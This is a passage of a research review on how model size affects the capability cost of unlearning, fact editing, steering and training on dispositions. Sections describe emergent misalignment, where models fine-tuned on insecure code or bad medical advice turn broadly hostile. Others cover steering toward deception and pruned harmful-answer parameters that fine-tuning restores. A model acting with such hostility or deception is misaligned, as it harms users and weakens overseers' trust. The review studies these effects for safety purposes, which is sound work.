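Larger size looks less favorable in a study of models that process both images and text. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 60 people, each with photographs, fingerprints, documents and relationships. They fine-tuned the models on all 60 and then tried to remove five. Before unlearning, every model answered 98.6% of questions about those five people's attributes and almost 100% of the same questions about the other 55. No size began with an advantage on these questions, which avoids the main problem in the Qwen2.5 study.

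The table shows the percentage of questions each model still answered after unlearning with one of the more selective methods. This method changes only the parameters in the language part of the model that matter most for the forget set. Identity questions ask who a document or picture belongs to. Reconstruction questions require combining clues, such as a relationship and an attribute.

| Model | Attributes of the five | Identity of the five | Reconstruction of the five | Attributes of the other 55 |
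|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 40.0% | 40.9% | 46.7% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 44.8% | 49.1% | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42.4% | 11.8% | 13.3% | 94.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 42.4% | 21.8% | 31.1% | 94.6% |

Increasing model size from 2B to 4B seems to reduce the damage to retained knowledge. Both models forgot a similar share of the attributes, but the 2B model lost about 21 points on the retained people and the 4B model only 6. The 8B model lost 36 points, but it also forgot much more, so the two larger models can't be compared directly on this result. They forgot closer amounts under a gentler method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Attribute scores for the five people fell by 21 points in the 8B model and 19 in the 4B, while scores for the retained people fell by 18 and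 11 points. The 8B model therefore appears to lose more on the retained people than the 4B for about the same removal.

The 7B and 13B LLaVA models scored the same as each other on both forgotten and retained attributes, but the 13B could still identify or reconstruct the forgotten people about twice as often. To remove those abilities as thoroughly as in the 7B, a developer would have to apply stronger unlearning to the 13B, which would probably reduce its other capabilities more.

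These patterns also depend on how much the model has to forget. When Sun and colleagues removed one person instead of five, the same method lowered the three Qwen models' scores on the retained people by 38, 31 and 33 points, from smallest to largest model. The 4B model no longer had a large advantage. The amount removed is less certain here, because only 42 attribute questions concern any one person.

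Every model was trained for one pass over the data at the same learning rate, but the effects varied widely. Gradient ascent barely changed LLaVA 7B, which still answered 97.6% of attribute questions about the five people to be forgotten. It lowered LLaVA 13B's score to 54.8% on those questions and to 66.5% on questions about retained people. An 11B Llama model, though similar in size to LLaVA 13B, forgot nearly as much (58.1%) but still answered 90.5% of the questions about retained people.

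After unlearning, a model that fails a direct question about a fact can often still answer the reverse question. Sun and colleagues took facts that the Qwen models had originally known in both directions and compared "what is this person's attribute?" (forward) with "whose attribute is this?" (reverse). After unlearning, the 2B, 4B and 8B models answered 17%, 40% and 4% of the forward questions, but 67%, 100% and 60% of the reverse ones. Testing only the forward direction, which was the one used in training, would make unlearning in the 8B model look almost complete.

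Two models of the same size can also lose very different amounts of capability. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, both fine-tuned on TOFU. They measured the percentage of word overlap with the correct answer. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training, as described above, and the KL method replaces the ordinary training with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions.

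| Method | Llama: drop on forget set | Llama: drop on retain set | Qwen: drop on forget set | Qwen: drop on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 6.3 | 1.5 | 22.7 | 11.4 |
| KL | 1.9 | −0.2 | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| NPO | 22.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 18.7 |

With the KL method, Llama lost none of its score on the retained authors and Qwen lost more than half, but Llama had also forgotten almost nothing. NPO allows a fairer comparison because it removed about the same amount from both models. Llama lost 15.8 points and Qwen lost 18.7, so most of the apparent difference comes from how strongly the models respond to a given dose. At roughly 22 points of forgetting, the method with the smallest loss of the three was NPO for Llama and gradient difference for Qwen, and Qwen lost less when each model used its best method. The ranking of these two equally large models therefore depends on whether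 the developer uses one method for both or the best method for each.

Lin and colleagues also gave the models a search tool, and scores fell on both the forget and the retain sets. Qwen gave blank answers to 25% to 58% of the questions about the forgotten authors, which lowers its forget score but doesn't show that it has lost the facts. Lin and colleagues didn't test the original models with the tool, so it isn't clear how much of this failure unlearning caused.

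### How editing methods change a fact

Unlearning removes an answer, while editing puts another in its place. Two of the best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat certain weight matrices as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads the name of a subject, such as Porto, a vector k that represents the subject enters the matrix W, and the output Wk carries information about it to later layers. ROME finds an output v that would make the model give the new answer, then adds a rank-one matrix to W so that

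(W + abᵀ)k = v

ROME sets the vectors a and b so that the edit changes the outputs for other subjects as little as possible. The edit has the same form as a rank-one LoRA update, but ROME calculates it directly rather than training it. ROME changes one layer, whereas MEMIT spreads the change over several and can insert many facts at once.

Small disturbances to other subjects still add up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) applied up to 1,000 successive edits to GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). With ROME, both models first lost earlier edits and general ability gradually. Then a single edit broke the model, which could no longer accept new edits, recall old ones or do ordinary language tasks. These disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The breakdown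 came after as few as 100 edits or as many as 1,000, depending on which facts the researchers sampled.

### ROME and MEMIT from 160 million to 12 billion parameters

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited six Pythia models and reported as a general finding that larger models suffer fewer side effects. In their discussion, however, they claim only that degradation is slower in larger models with ROME, and that the effect of MEMIT appears not to depend on size. Their detailed scores, shown in the table as accuracy on MMLU, support even less than that.

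| Pythia model | Unedited | After 10 ROME edits | After 50 ROME edits | After 100 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 24.4% | 0% | 0% | 24.7% |
| 410M | 26.1% | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |
| 1B | 25.5% | 25.5% | 0.2% | 25.5% |
| 2.8B | 28.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 25.6% |
| 6.9B | 25.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 25.6% |
| 12B | 26.2% | 2.6% | 0% | 25.9% |

After ten ROME edits, the two middle sizes did best and the two largest had almost completely collapsed. By 50 edits, every size was at or near zero. These results don't suggest that damage falls steadily as models grow.

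The unedited models all scored near chance, so these scores measure little of what the models know. A score of 0% means a model has stopped producing usable answers. Li and colleagues describe heavily edited models that returned empty strings or random characters. The 1B model's unchanged score is misleading, because its accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 25.4% to 0.5% after the same ten edits.

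The ranking of the model sizes could easily be due to chance. All the edits came from one fixed draw of facts, and Gupta and colleagues found that a single model's breaking point can vary tenfold between draws. One disabling edit among the first ten would make the 12B model look more fragile than the 1B.

The MEMIT results show no clear damage at any size, but this is weak evidence for models that scored at chance before editing. The MEMIT scores for the 2.8B and 6.9B models are also identical on all four benchmarks at every number of edits, apparently because of a copying error. These scores are closer to those of the unedited 6.9B model than to those of the unedited 2.8B model, so the study probably has no usable MEMIT results for 2.8B.

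In models that start well above chance, the effect of editing on general ability depends heavily on the method and the model family. Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B kept its MMLU score of about 46% through 1,000 edits with a method called PMET, while Mistral 7B fell to zero after 20. Llama 2 also kept its score through 1,000 edits with another method, MEND, but Gupta and colleagues found that MEND couldn't make repeated edits stick in the models they tested. Li and colleagues didn't measure how many edits succeeded, so Llama 2 may have kept its score because the edits changed little.

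### Fine-tuning-based edits up to 72 billion parameters

In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did measure success, and tested much larger models. They argue that fine-tuning had a poor reputation as an editing method because researchers trained on each fact until the model had memorized it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Their version passes repeatedly over all the facts in small batches and trains only a selected part of one layer. When new facts arrive, it trains on them together with the old edits, which is a form of replay.

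One study made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and tested general ability on five benchmarks, including MMLU and grade-school mathematics. About 99% of edits succeeded at every size. The 7B model's average benchmark score rose slightly, from 58.5 to 59.3, and the 14B model's fell by about one point. The two largest models stayed within about a point of their original scores when the edits were made to a layer at the same relative depth as in the 7B model. When the edits were made to the same layer number instead, the score of one of these two models fell further.

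The 7B model lost so little capability that larger models could hardly do better. When the researchers rephrased the question, larger models gave the new answer less often, with rates of 83% at 7B, about 78% at 14B and 65% to 70% in the two largest. Judged by whether the new fact survives paraphrase, the edits changed the larger models less, so their small losses don't show that the same change would harm them less. The choice of layer may have hurt the larger models' results, because the researchers searched for the best layer only in smaller models and used the 7B setting for the larger Qwen models.

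Yang and colleagues report that RLEdit and UltraEdit, the strongest competing methods in their tests, degraded more on 14B models than on smaller ones. In their largest experiment, they used their own method to make 100,000 edits to a 72B model. The edited model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the original questions and 57.6% of the rephrased ones, and its average benchmark score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters also largely kept their general ability after 100,000 edits with this method, so a developer doesn't need a very large model to make that many edits.

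## Whether knowledge and dispositions separate with scale

A developer who makes a model more polite usually wants it to keep its knowledge. If a larger model loses less knowledge when its dispositions change, this could be because knowledge and dispositions are more separate inside it. But "separate" can mean at least four things, and they can be separate in one sense but not in another.

### Four senses of separability

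- A change has a low cost at matched effect if the developer can shift the disposition by a given amount with little loss of knowledge.
- A disposition and a piece of knowledge have distinct directions if they correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activations.
- They have distinct parameters if setting some parameters to zero removes the disposition and leaves the knowledge.
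- They respond independently to training if ordinary training can move either one without the other.

Knowledge and dispositions can depend on distinct activation directions but share parameters. Suppose a model's politeness depends on the sum of two activations, h₁ + h₂, and its answer to a factual question depends on their difference, h₁ − h₂. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so steering along (1, 1) changes the politeness but not the answer. However, a parameter that feeds into only one of the two activations affects both behaviors, so setting it to zero would change the answer as well as the politeness.

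Something similar may happen in real models. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a small set of directions that exist in the model before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same directions from the parameter updates made no difference.

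A small capability loss doesn't require knowledge and dispositions to be separate inside the model either. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to refuse harmful requests, it lost almost no reasoning ability if it learned from its own answers, but a great deal if it learned from another model's answers. The small loss therefore came from the training recipe.

Training can change a behavior and a capability together even when they depend on different parameters. Even if refusal depended on a hundred parameters that nothing else used, fine-tuning on short refusals would also adjust the parameters that control answer length, and a model that answers too briefly may do worse at mathematics.

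### From falling cost to growing separability

Cost is easier to measure than internal organization, so it is tempting to infer one from the other. The inference needs three premises:

1. At matched effect, larger models lose less knowledge when a developer changes a disposition.
2. The developer's intervention is equally well aimed at every size.
3. Spare capacity does not explain the lower cost.

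The evidence that capability cost falls with scale is weak. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off at every model size, and Hao and colleagues' steering lowered MMLU scores more in the larger Llama model. The strongest evidence for a falling cost is that larger models usually keep a greater share of what they knew, even when they lose as many points as smaller ones. However, most of that evidence comes from general instruction fine-tuning, not from changes to a single disposition.

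Capability loss can also shrink because the developer targets the behavior more accurately. Suppose a steering vector for honesty is only partly aligned with the model's true honesty direction. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, each unit of push toward honesty brings 0.75 units of push in other directions, compared with 0.33 at a cosine of 0.95. A developer who gets a more accurate vector from the larger model will do less damage, even if honesty and knowledge overlap just as much in both models.

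C_N(b) refers to the best recipe at each size, so a thorough search over layers, data and methods should find a well-aimed intervention for every model. Several of the steering and editing studies reused one layer setting across sizes, so they may not have found one.

A new disposition seems to take up very little of a model's capacity, which weakens another possible explanation for why a larger model might lose less capability, that it simply has more capacity to spare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have produced emergent misalignment with rank-one LoRA adapters, which have only 8,192 parameters for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which would leave less to store.

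Steering would be a cleaner test because it stores nothing in the parameters. If larger models lost less capability than smaller ones when steered to the same change in behavior, spare capacity for new information could not be the reason. Existing comparisons don't establish that larger models lose less.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not strictly follow. A larger model's internal features might change less during training, as they did in some of Graldi and colleagues' wide image networks, and that would protect knowledge whether or not it was separate from dispositions.

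### Superposition and interference

A more direct argument for growing separability comes from geometry. In interpretability research, a feature is anything that a model represents as a direction in its activations, such as whether a text is in French or whether the user is angry. A model's width, m, is the number of activations it has for each token at a given layer, usually a few thousand. At most m directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but models appear to represent many more features than that, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the model also registers a faint signal for every feature that overlaps with it.

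Two random directions overlap less in a wider model. In a model of width m, the squared components of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so each squared component of a random direction is 1/m on average. We can choose the axes so that the first direction lies along one of them, which makes its overlap with the second direction a single component of the second. The squared overlap is therefore 1/m on average, and the overlap itself is typically about 1/√m.

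| Width | Typical overlap of two features | Typical interference from 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.31 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

The last column is for the case where 100 other features are active at full strength. Their overlaps are positive as often as negative, so they partly cancel and the total is typically √(100/m).

Width grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. If depth grows in proportion to width, the parameter count grows roughly as the cube of the width. A model with ten times as many parameters is then about 2.2 times as wide, which reduces the typical overlap by only a third.

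Steering may not disturb unrelated features any less in a wider model. In a model of width m, adding a vector of length α along a disposition's direction disturbs an unrelated feature by about α/√m. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the disturbance if α stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if the wider model needs a vector twice as long for the same change in behavior.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested the geometry in a toy model that squeezes many features into m numbers and tries to recover them. They could make it represent only the most common features or pack in all of them. When it packed in all of them, its error fell in proportion to 1/m across a wide range of feature frequencies. Training can't avoid the overlap entirely, because among ν features of length 1, at least one pair must overlap by

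√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more. With 50,000 features and a width of 1,000, this is 0.031, about the typical overlap of two random directions.

Liu and colleagues also found strong superposition in four families of open language models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives their fitted exponent for the effect of width on loss as 0.91 ± 0.04, where 1 would mean exact inverse proportion. At 0.91, doubling the width cuts the width-dependent part of the loss by 47%.

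But a model may use extra width to represent more features rather than to reduce the overlap between them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that, in the toy model, only some features get a direction below a critical width, and the error falls in inverse proportion to width only above it. A larger language model could likewise use much of its width for rare facts and fine distinctions, leaving the features that smaller models already represent with nearly as much overlap as before.

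The geometric argument also assumes that features are unrelated, but some dispositions are closely related to knowledge. To flatter people, for example, a model needs some representation of what they believe. Training may give such features similar directions because they are useful together, even when the model has room to separate them. The missing experiment would change a disposition at several widths and check whether interference predicts the damage to capabilities. Ramasesh and colleagues came closest. They found that larger pretrained image networks had more nearly orthogonal representations and forgot less, but they did not show that one caused the other.

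A change that needs few dimensions can still overlap with the model's other abilities. A LoRA update of rank one or two could be enough to adapt even GPT-3, but ROME's edits also have rank one, and a few of them can severely degrade a model.

### Neurons in small and large models

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neural networks are much less tangled than superposition suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons (the hidden units in a layer) in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

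The essay compares networks of different sizes, but only image networks. Cammarata trained the same design at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found that most neurons were understandable at every size. A small network might have one neuron for all kinds of cars, while a larger one has neurons for many specific cars. On this account, a network with limited capacity represents related things with the same neuron, whereas superposition would also make it combine unrelated things.

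The two accounts suggest different kinds of damage. If unrelated features overlap, training a small model to refuse weapons requests could harm its French or arithmetic. If small models instead use coarser concepts, the damage should fall mainly on neighboring subjects, such as harmless chemistry, and a larger model should be better at distinguishing those subjects from weapons requests. That improvement would barely show in tests that average over many subjects.

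Most of the evidence from language models comes from studies of a single model size. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured one model with 35 billion parameters in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Their leading example uses Llama 3.1 8B, and their summary of the findings does not compare model sizes.

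*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a response on the forum LessWrong, compares 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons each model must keep active on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The share also fell with size in the three other families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models.

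Whether this means better separation depends on which matters more, the proportion of shared neurons or their number. If two unrelated tokens each used a random set of neurons, 37.9% of one token's neurons would also serve the other in the smallest Gemma 3, compared with 21.5% in the largest. The number of shared neurons would rise from about 5,000 to about 61,000. The proportion is probably the better guide to damage, since it describes how much of one computation a change to the other could disturb. But the neurons a token uses aren't random, and inneratom-ai did not sort neurons by whether they serve knowledge or dispositions.

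### Separate parameters for harmful answers

The most direct evidence for growing separability comes from removing parameters. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, gave each parameter W a score for its contribution to harmful answers:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

Here L is the model's loss on a harmful answer. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly −I, so a strongly negative I means the parameter helps produce the answer. The researchers excluded parameters that also mattered for ordinary tasks and set the most harmful of the rest to zero. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters (70,000 to 140,000 in a 14-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks designed to get around refusals. General ability stayed largely intact. Instruction following suffered most, and the models refused harmless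 questions about finance more often.

The method protects ordinary abilities by design, but it still left enough parameters available to stop the harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues could not use the same method to remove factual knowledge separately. This suggests that the parameters behind some behaviors are more distinct than those behind facts.

They also report that the separation strengthens with scale. Size may not be the direct cause, because alignment training also has a large effect. Aligned models showed more separation than their pretrained versions, and across OLMo-3-7B checkpoints, separation beyond refusal appeared only once preference optimization began. A larger model might show more separation because it learned more from its alignment training.

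Harmful generation also depends partly on ability. When the researchers prevented a pruned model from refusing, it often wrote incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, so it had lost some ability to produce one. Most of the knowledge seems to have survived, since pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. This recovery fits Ji and colleagues' observation that alignment is easily reversed, and it shows that a behavior with distinct parameters can return after it is removed.

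### Steering traits and steering facts

Steering also works better on some targets than on others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and compared the results with telling the model how to behave. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the intended behavior.

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
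| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can adjust dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The model evidently had that knowledge, since a prompt brought it out. Steering probably failed where prompting worked because a steering vector shifts the model's activations in the same direction at every token. That suits a constant tendency such as cheerfulness, but which fact about Marie Curie is relevant depends on the question. The result may therefore reflect the limits of a fixed vector more than any separation between knowledge and dispositions inside the model.

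Across all the behaviors, coherence ratings averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance ratings averaged 44.0 and around 80, so these results are not evidence that steering has a low capability cost. The ranking of targets was also unstable. In the experiment that varied steering strength, character types and styles reached the highest scores, and personality traits peaked lower.

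Bas and Novak tested whether behaviors were easier to steer when the examples for and against them were further apart, and found almost no correlation (−0.05). Building the vector from more examples allowed stronger steering, which supports the concern that differences in how well vectors are aimed can be mistaken for differences between models. They used one model and one layer, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of model size. They suggest that larger models with better-separated representations might respond differently to steering that requires knowledge.

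### Emergent misalignment by size

If dispositions became more separate from one another as models grew, bad training in one area should spread less in larger models. The evidence so far suggests that it spreads at least as much. Betley and colleagues discovered this spread, known as emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

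Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then had both complete 240 sentences, such as one about what they would do after a betrayal. The secure-code version of the largest model wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote that it would confront the person with a gun. Another model rated the completions from 0 to 10, and the gap between the two versions' ratings was the measure of emergent misalignment.

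The gap was 3.7 points in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 and close to zero in the smallest models. Its correlation with model size was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for reckless medical advice. For code, only two open models, both above 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. The gap did not always grow with size. Llama 3.1 70B had a larger average gap than a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, although Llama's gap was statistically clear in only one run.

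These figures compare models trained for one pass on the same number of examples, and a larger model may have learned more from them. Models that started out better aligned also fell further, even when the researchers controlled for size, so part of the trend could come from differences in starting alignment.

When models were trained on insecure code, emergent misalignment usually appeared late in training. On average, they had learned 93% of the task before it appeared, so stopping early could often prevent it. Even in the largest models, then, learning to write insecure code was partly separable from becoming hostile. When models were trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no model could learn 90% of the task without it.

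Other results are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which medical training led to misaligned answers about 42% of the time in Qwen3-32B and at most 9% of the time in Qwen3-8B. They read Dickson's study of models from 1 to 32 billion parameters as pointing slightly the other way, without statistical significance. *Position* (2026) reports that misalignment rates for Llama and Gemma models stayed below 10% in Turner and colleagues' experiments with advice about extreme sports. Rates that low should be read with care, because *Position* also reports that when a model was fine-tuned on harmless but odd preferences, 4.5% to 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned.

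Domingues and colleagues trained eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. Qwen3-8B was slightly more susceptible than Qwen3-32B, the opposite of Chua and colleagues' result. Model family mattered far more than size. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral shifted more than seven times as much as a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

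How far bad behavior spreads seems to depend on the training data too. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a fine-tuned model behaved worse on questions it had represented as closer to the training data before fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behavior. The misalignment directions from medical and financial training were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical and code training were unrelated (−0.04), which is hard to explain with a single persona behind every case. These results also mean that larger models might generalize further because they represent more situations as alike, which would be a gain in understanding as well as a risk.

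A model that turns hostile after training on insecure code may know as much as before. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), misaligned versions of Qwen3.6-27B scored within about a point of the original on MMLU and were modestly worse at following instructions. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no change in MMLU after training on a malicious character, but a consistent decline after training on incorrect advice. That decline could partly reflect a change in disposition rather than lost knowledge, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers may also choose them on a test.

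Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence against dispositions being separate from one another, but the intact MMLU scores are evidence that dispositions can change with little loss of knowledge. Domingues and colleagues include a smaller and a larger model in two of their model families, so their results can show whether that loss shrinks with size. They measure misalignment shift as the rise in bad behavior divided by the largest rise possible, so an increase from 10% to 28% counts as 0.2. They measure capability as the average score on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following.

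| Model | Misalignment shift | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |

The two Gemma models changed by almost the same amount, but only the smaller one lost capability. Both Qwen models kept their capability, but the smaller one lost twice as much coherence as the larger one for a slightly larger shift. These results come close to comparing side effects at equal changes in disposition, and the larger model did better in both families. However, there are only two pairs, with one training run per model and dataset. The results are also averages over 13 datasets, and the shifts on individual datasets could differ. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers, which were most common in the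 model that lost the most coherence.

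## How far the comparisons can be trusted

Researchers who compare model sizes usually work with models that others trained for another purpose. They can test only a few sizes, and they seldom repeat a training run with a new seed, the number that determines random elements of the run, such as the order of the examples. These limits affect work on fine-tuning, steering, unlearning and editing. The table shows how researchers set up the main comparisons.

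| Study | Models | Held equal across sizes | Tuning and repeats | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Image networks, 5.7M–86.7M | Skill at the new task | Several learning rates | Less forgetting |
| Bethune and colleagues | Their own, 41M–1.27B | Stopping at the best result on new data | One rule for the learning rate, one run per setting | Less forgetting |
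| Marek and colleagues | Their own, mostly up to 46M | Pretraining loss and loss on new text | Several penalty strengths | Less forgetting |
| Han and colleagues | Pythia, 160M–12B | Amount of new text | Learning rate chosen per model, mostly three seeds | Less forgetting |
| Luo and colleagues | BLOOMZ, 1.1B–7.1B | Training | Same learning rate | More forgetting |
| Harmon and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B–32B | Nothing (published models) | Left to the developers | Slightly less in points, clearly less as a share |
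| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B–14B | Skill at the new task | Many settings per size | Same trade-off |
| Thede and colleagues | Three families, 4B–80B | Training | Same learning rate, each trained model tested three times | No consistent trend |
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic's own, 13M–52B | Training method | Feedback mostly on 52B answers | Loss turns into a gain |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B–32B | Safety gain, roughly | LoRA at every size | Little loss at any size |
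| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Steering coefficient | Coefficients not rescaled | More coherent text, larger MMLU loss |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–7B | Stopping rule (one of two methods) | Averaged over seeds | Similar forgetting, higher retained utility |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Pythia, 160M–12B | Number of edits | One draw of facts | No steady trend |
| Yang, Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B–72B | Number of edits | Layer chosen on smaller models | Little loss at any size |
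| Domingues and colleagues | Gemma 3 and Qwen3 pairs, 4B–32B | Training data, with similar shifts | One run per model and dataset | Less coherence lost |

Fewer than half of these comparisons held the amount of behavior change even roughly equal across models. Researchers can fix that by training or steering each model until its behavior changes by the same amount, but the problems below would remain.

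### Families differ in more than size

The models in *Pythia* (2023) share an architecture and saw their training data in the same order, which makes them one of the best-controlled families for comparing sizes. According to *Hidden Holes* (2024), they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that two of the smaller ones were each pretrained on about 300 billion tokens. If every size saw the same amount, the smallest model had about 4,300 pretraining tokens per parameter and the largest had 25.

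Marek and colleagues found that a model of fixed size forgets more after longer pretraining. Han and colleagues compared Pythia models that ranged from about 1,900 pretraining tokens per parameter at 160M to 25 at 12B. The smallest forgot 14 times as much as the largest, perhaps partly because its long pretraining relative to its size had left it less spare capacity. The gap in tokens per parameter may be wider in newer families. Marek and colleagues put the upper end for released models at 60,000, and a model with fifty times as many parameters trained on the same data would have 1,200.

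Bethune and colleagues largely avoided this problem by pretraining every model on roughly 100 tokens per parameter. Their larger models still forgot less, so differences in that ratio can't fully explain the trend. But their largest model therefore saw about 20 times as much text as their smallest. Two models of different sizes can't match in both total tokens and tokens per parameter. Separating the effect of model size from that of pretraining requires training models of each size on several amounts of text. Bethune and colleagues judged that this would take too much compute, and Marek and colleagues managed it only with very small models.

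Bethune and colleagues' three smaller models also had higher learning rates in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, a higher pretraining rate reduced later forgetting and a higher fine-tuning rate increased it. The published results don't show which effect was stronger.

Models with the same family name may also come from different releases. Thede and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B. Their Qwen models were a 4B from an updated release, a 14B from the original release and an 80B with a different architecture. Developers had already instruction-tuned all seven models, and their methods may have differed between releases. Such differences could affect forgetting, since general instruction tuning roughly halved the forgetting score of a 7B model in Luo and colleagues' comparison of LLaMA and Alpaca. A small model may also have been trained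 to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 this way, but not the 27B. None of the comparisons in the table tests whether distilled models forget differently.

Even the same data in the same order may affect small and large models differently. Developers often save code and mathematics for late in pretraining, and a small model might have learned these skills less well before any intervention began. In Harwani and Zheng's experiments, narrow image networks had more trouble than wide ones with material seen late in training, but language models of every size had trouble with it.

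### Tuning at one size and reusing the result

An equal amount of tuning can favor larger models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, pretrained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many random combinations of learning rate and other settings. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million.

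At these rates, a researcher who tries four random combinations has a 28% chance of finding at least one good one for the small model, or 1 − (1 − 0.079)⁴, and a 73% chance for the large one. Reaching 73% with the small model takes 16 tries. A researcher who tries four at each size will therefore tend to underrate the small model, and some of the apparent benefit of scale will come from larger models being easier to tune.

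The effect was large enough to hide one of the best-known regularities in the field, the smooth fall in pretraining loss as models grow. Lourie and colleagues could not see this trend with 4 combinations per size and could not estimate it reliably with 16. They saw it clearly with 64 and estimated it accurately with 256. They studied only pretraining, so the same numbers may not apply to fine-tuning. Still, Thede and colleagues used a single learning rate of 0.000001 for instruction fine-tuning at every size from 4B to 80B. Their study is therefore a fair test of reusing a recipe, but it is less informative about what each model could have kept with its own recipe. A real trend could disappear if the chosen rate suited some sizes better than others.

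To compare how much ability models of different sizes lose, researchers need to tune each model for the least loss at a given amount of learning. That setting may be far from the one that learns the most. Han and colleagues looked for the learning rate at which each model learned the most Korean. For Pythia-160M this was 0.0003, but at that rate the model collapsed and forgot 3.1 nats. At a tenth of that rate, it forgot less than 1.5 nats. They used the lower rate when comparing sizes. With the higher rate, the smallest model would have forgotten about 31 times as much as the largest, rather than 14 times.

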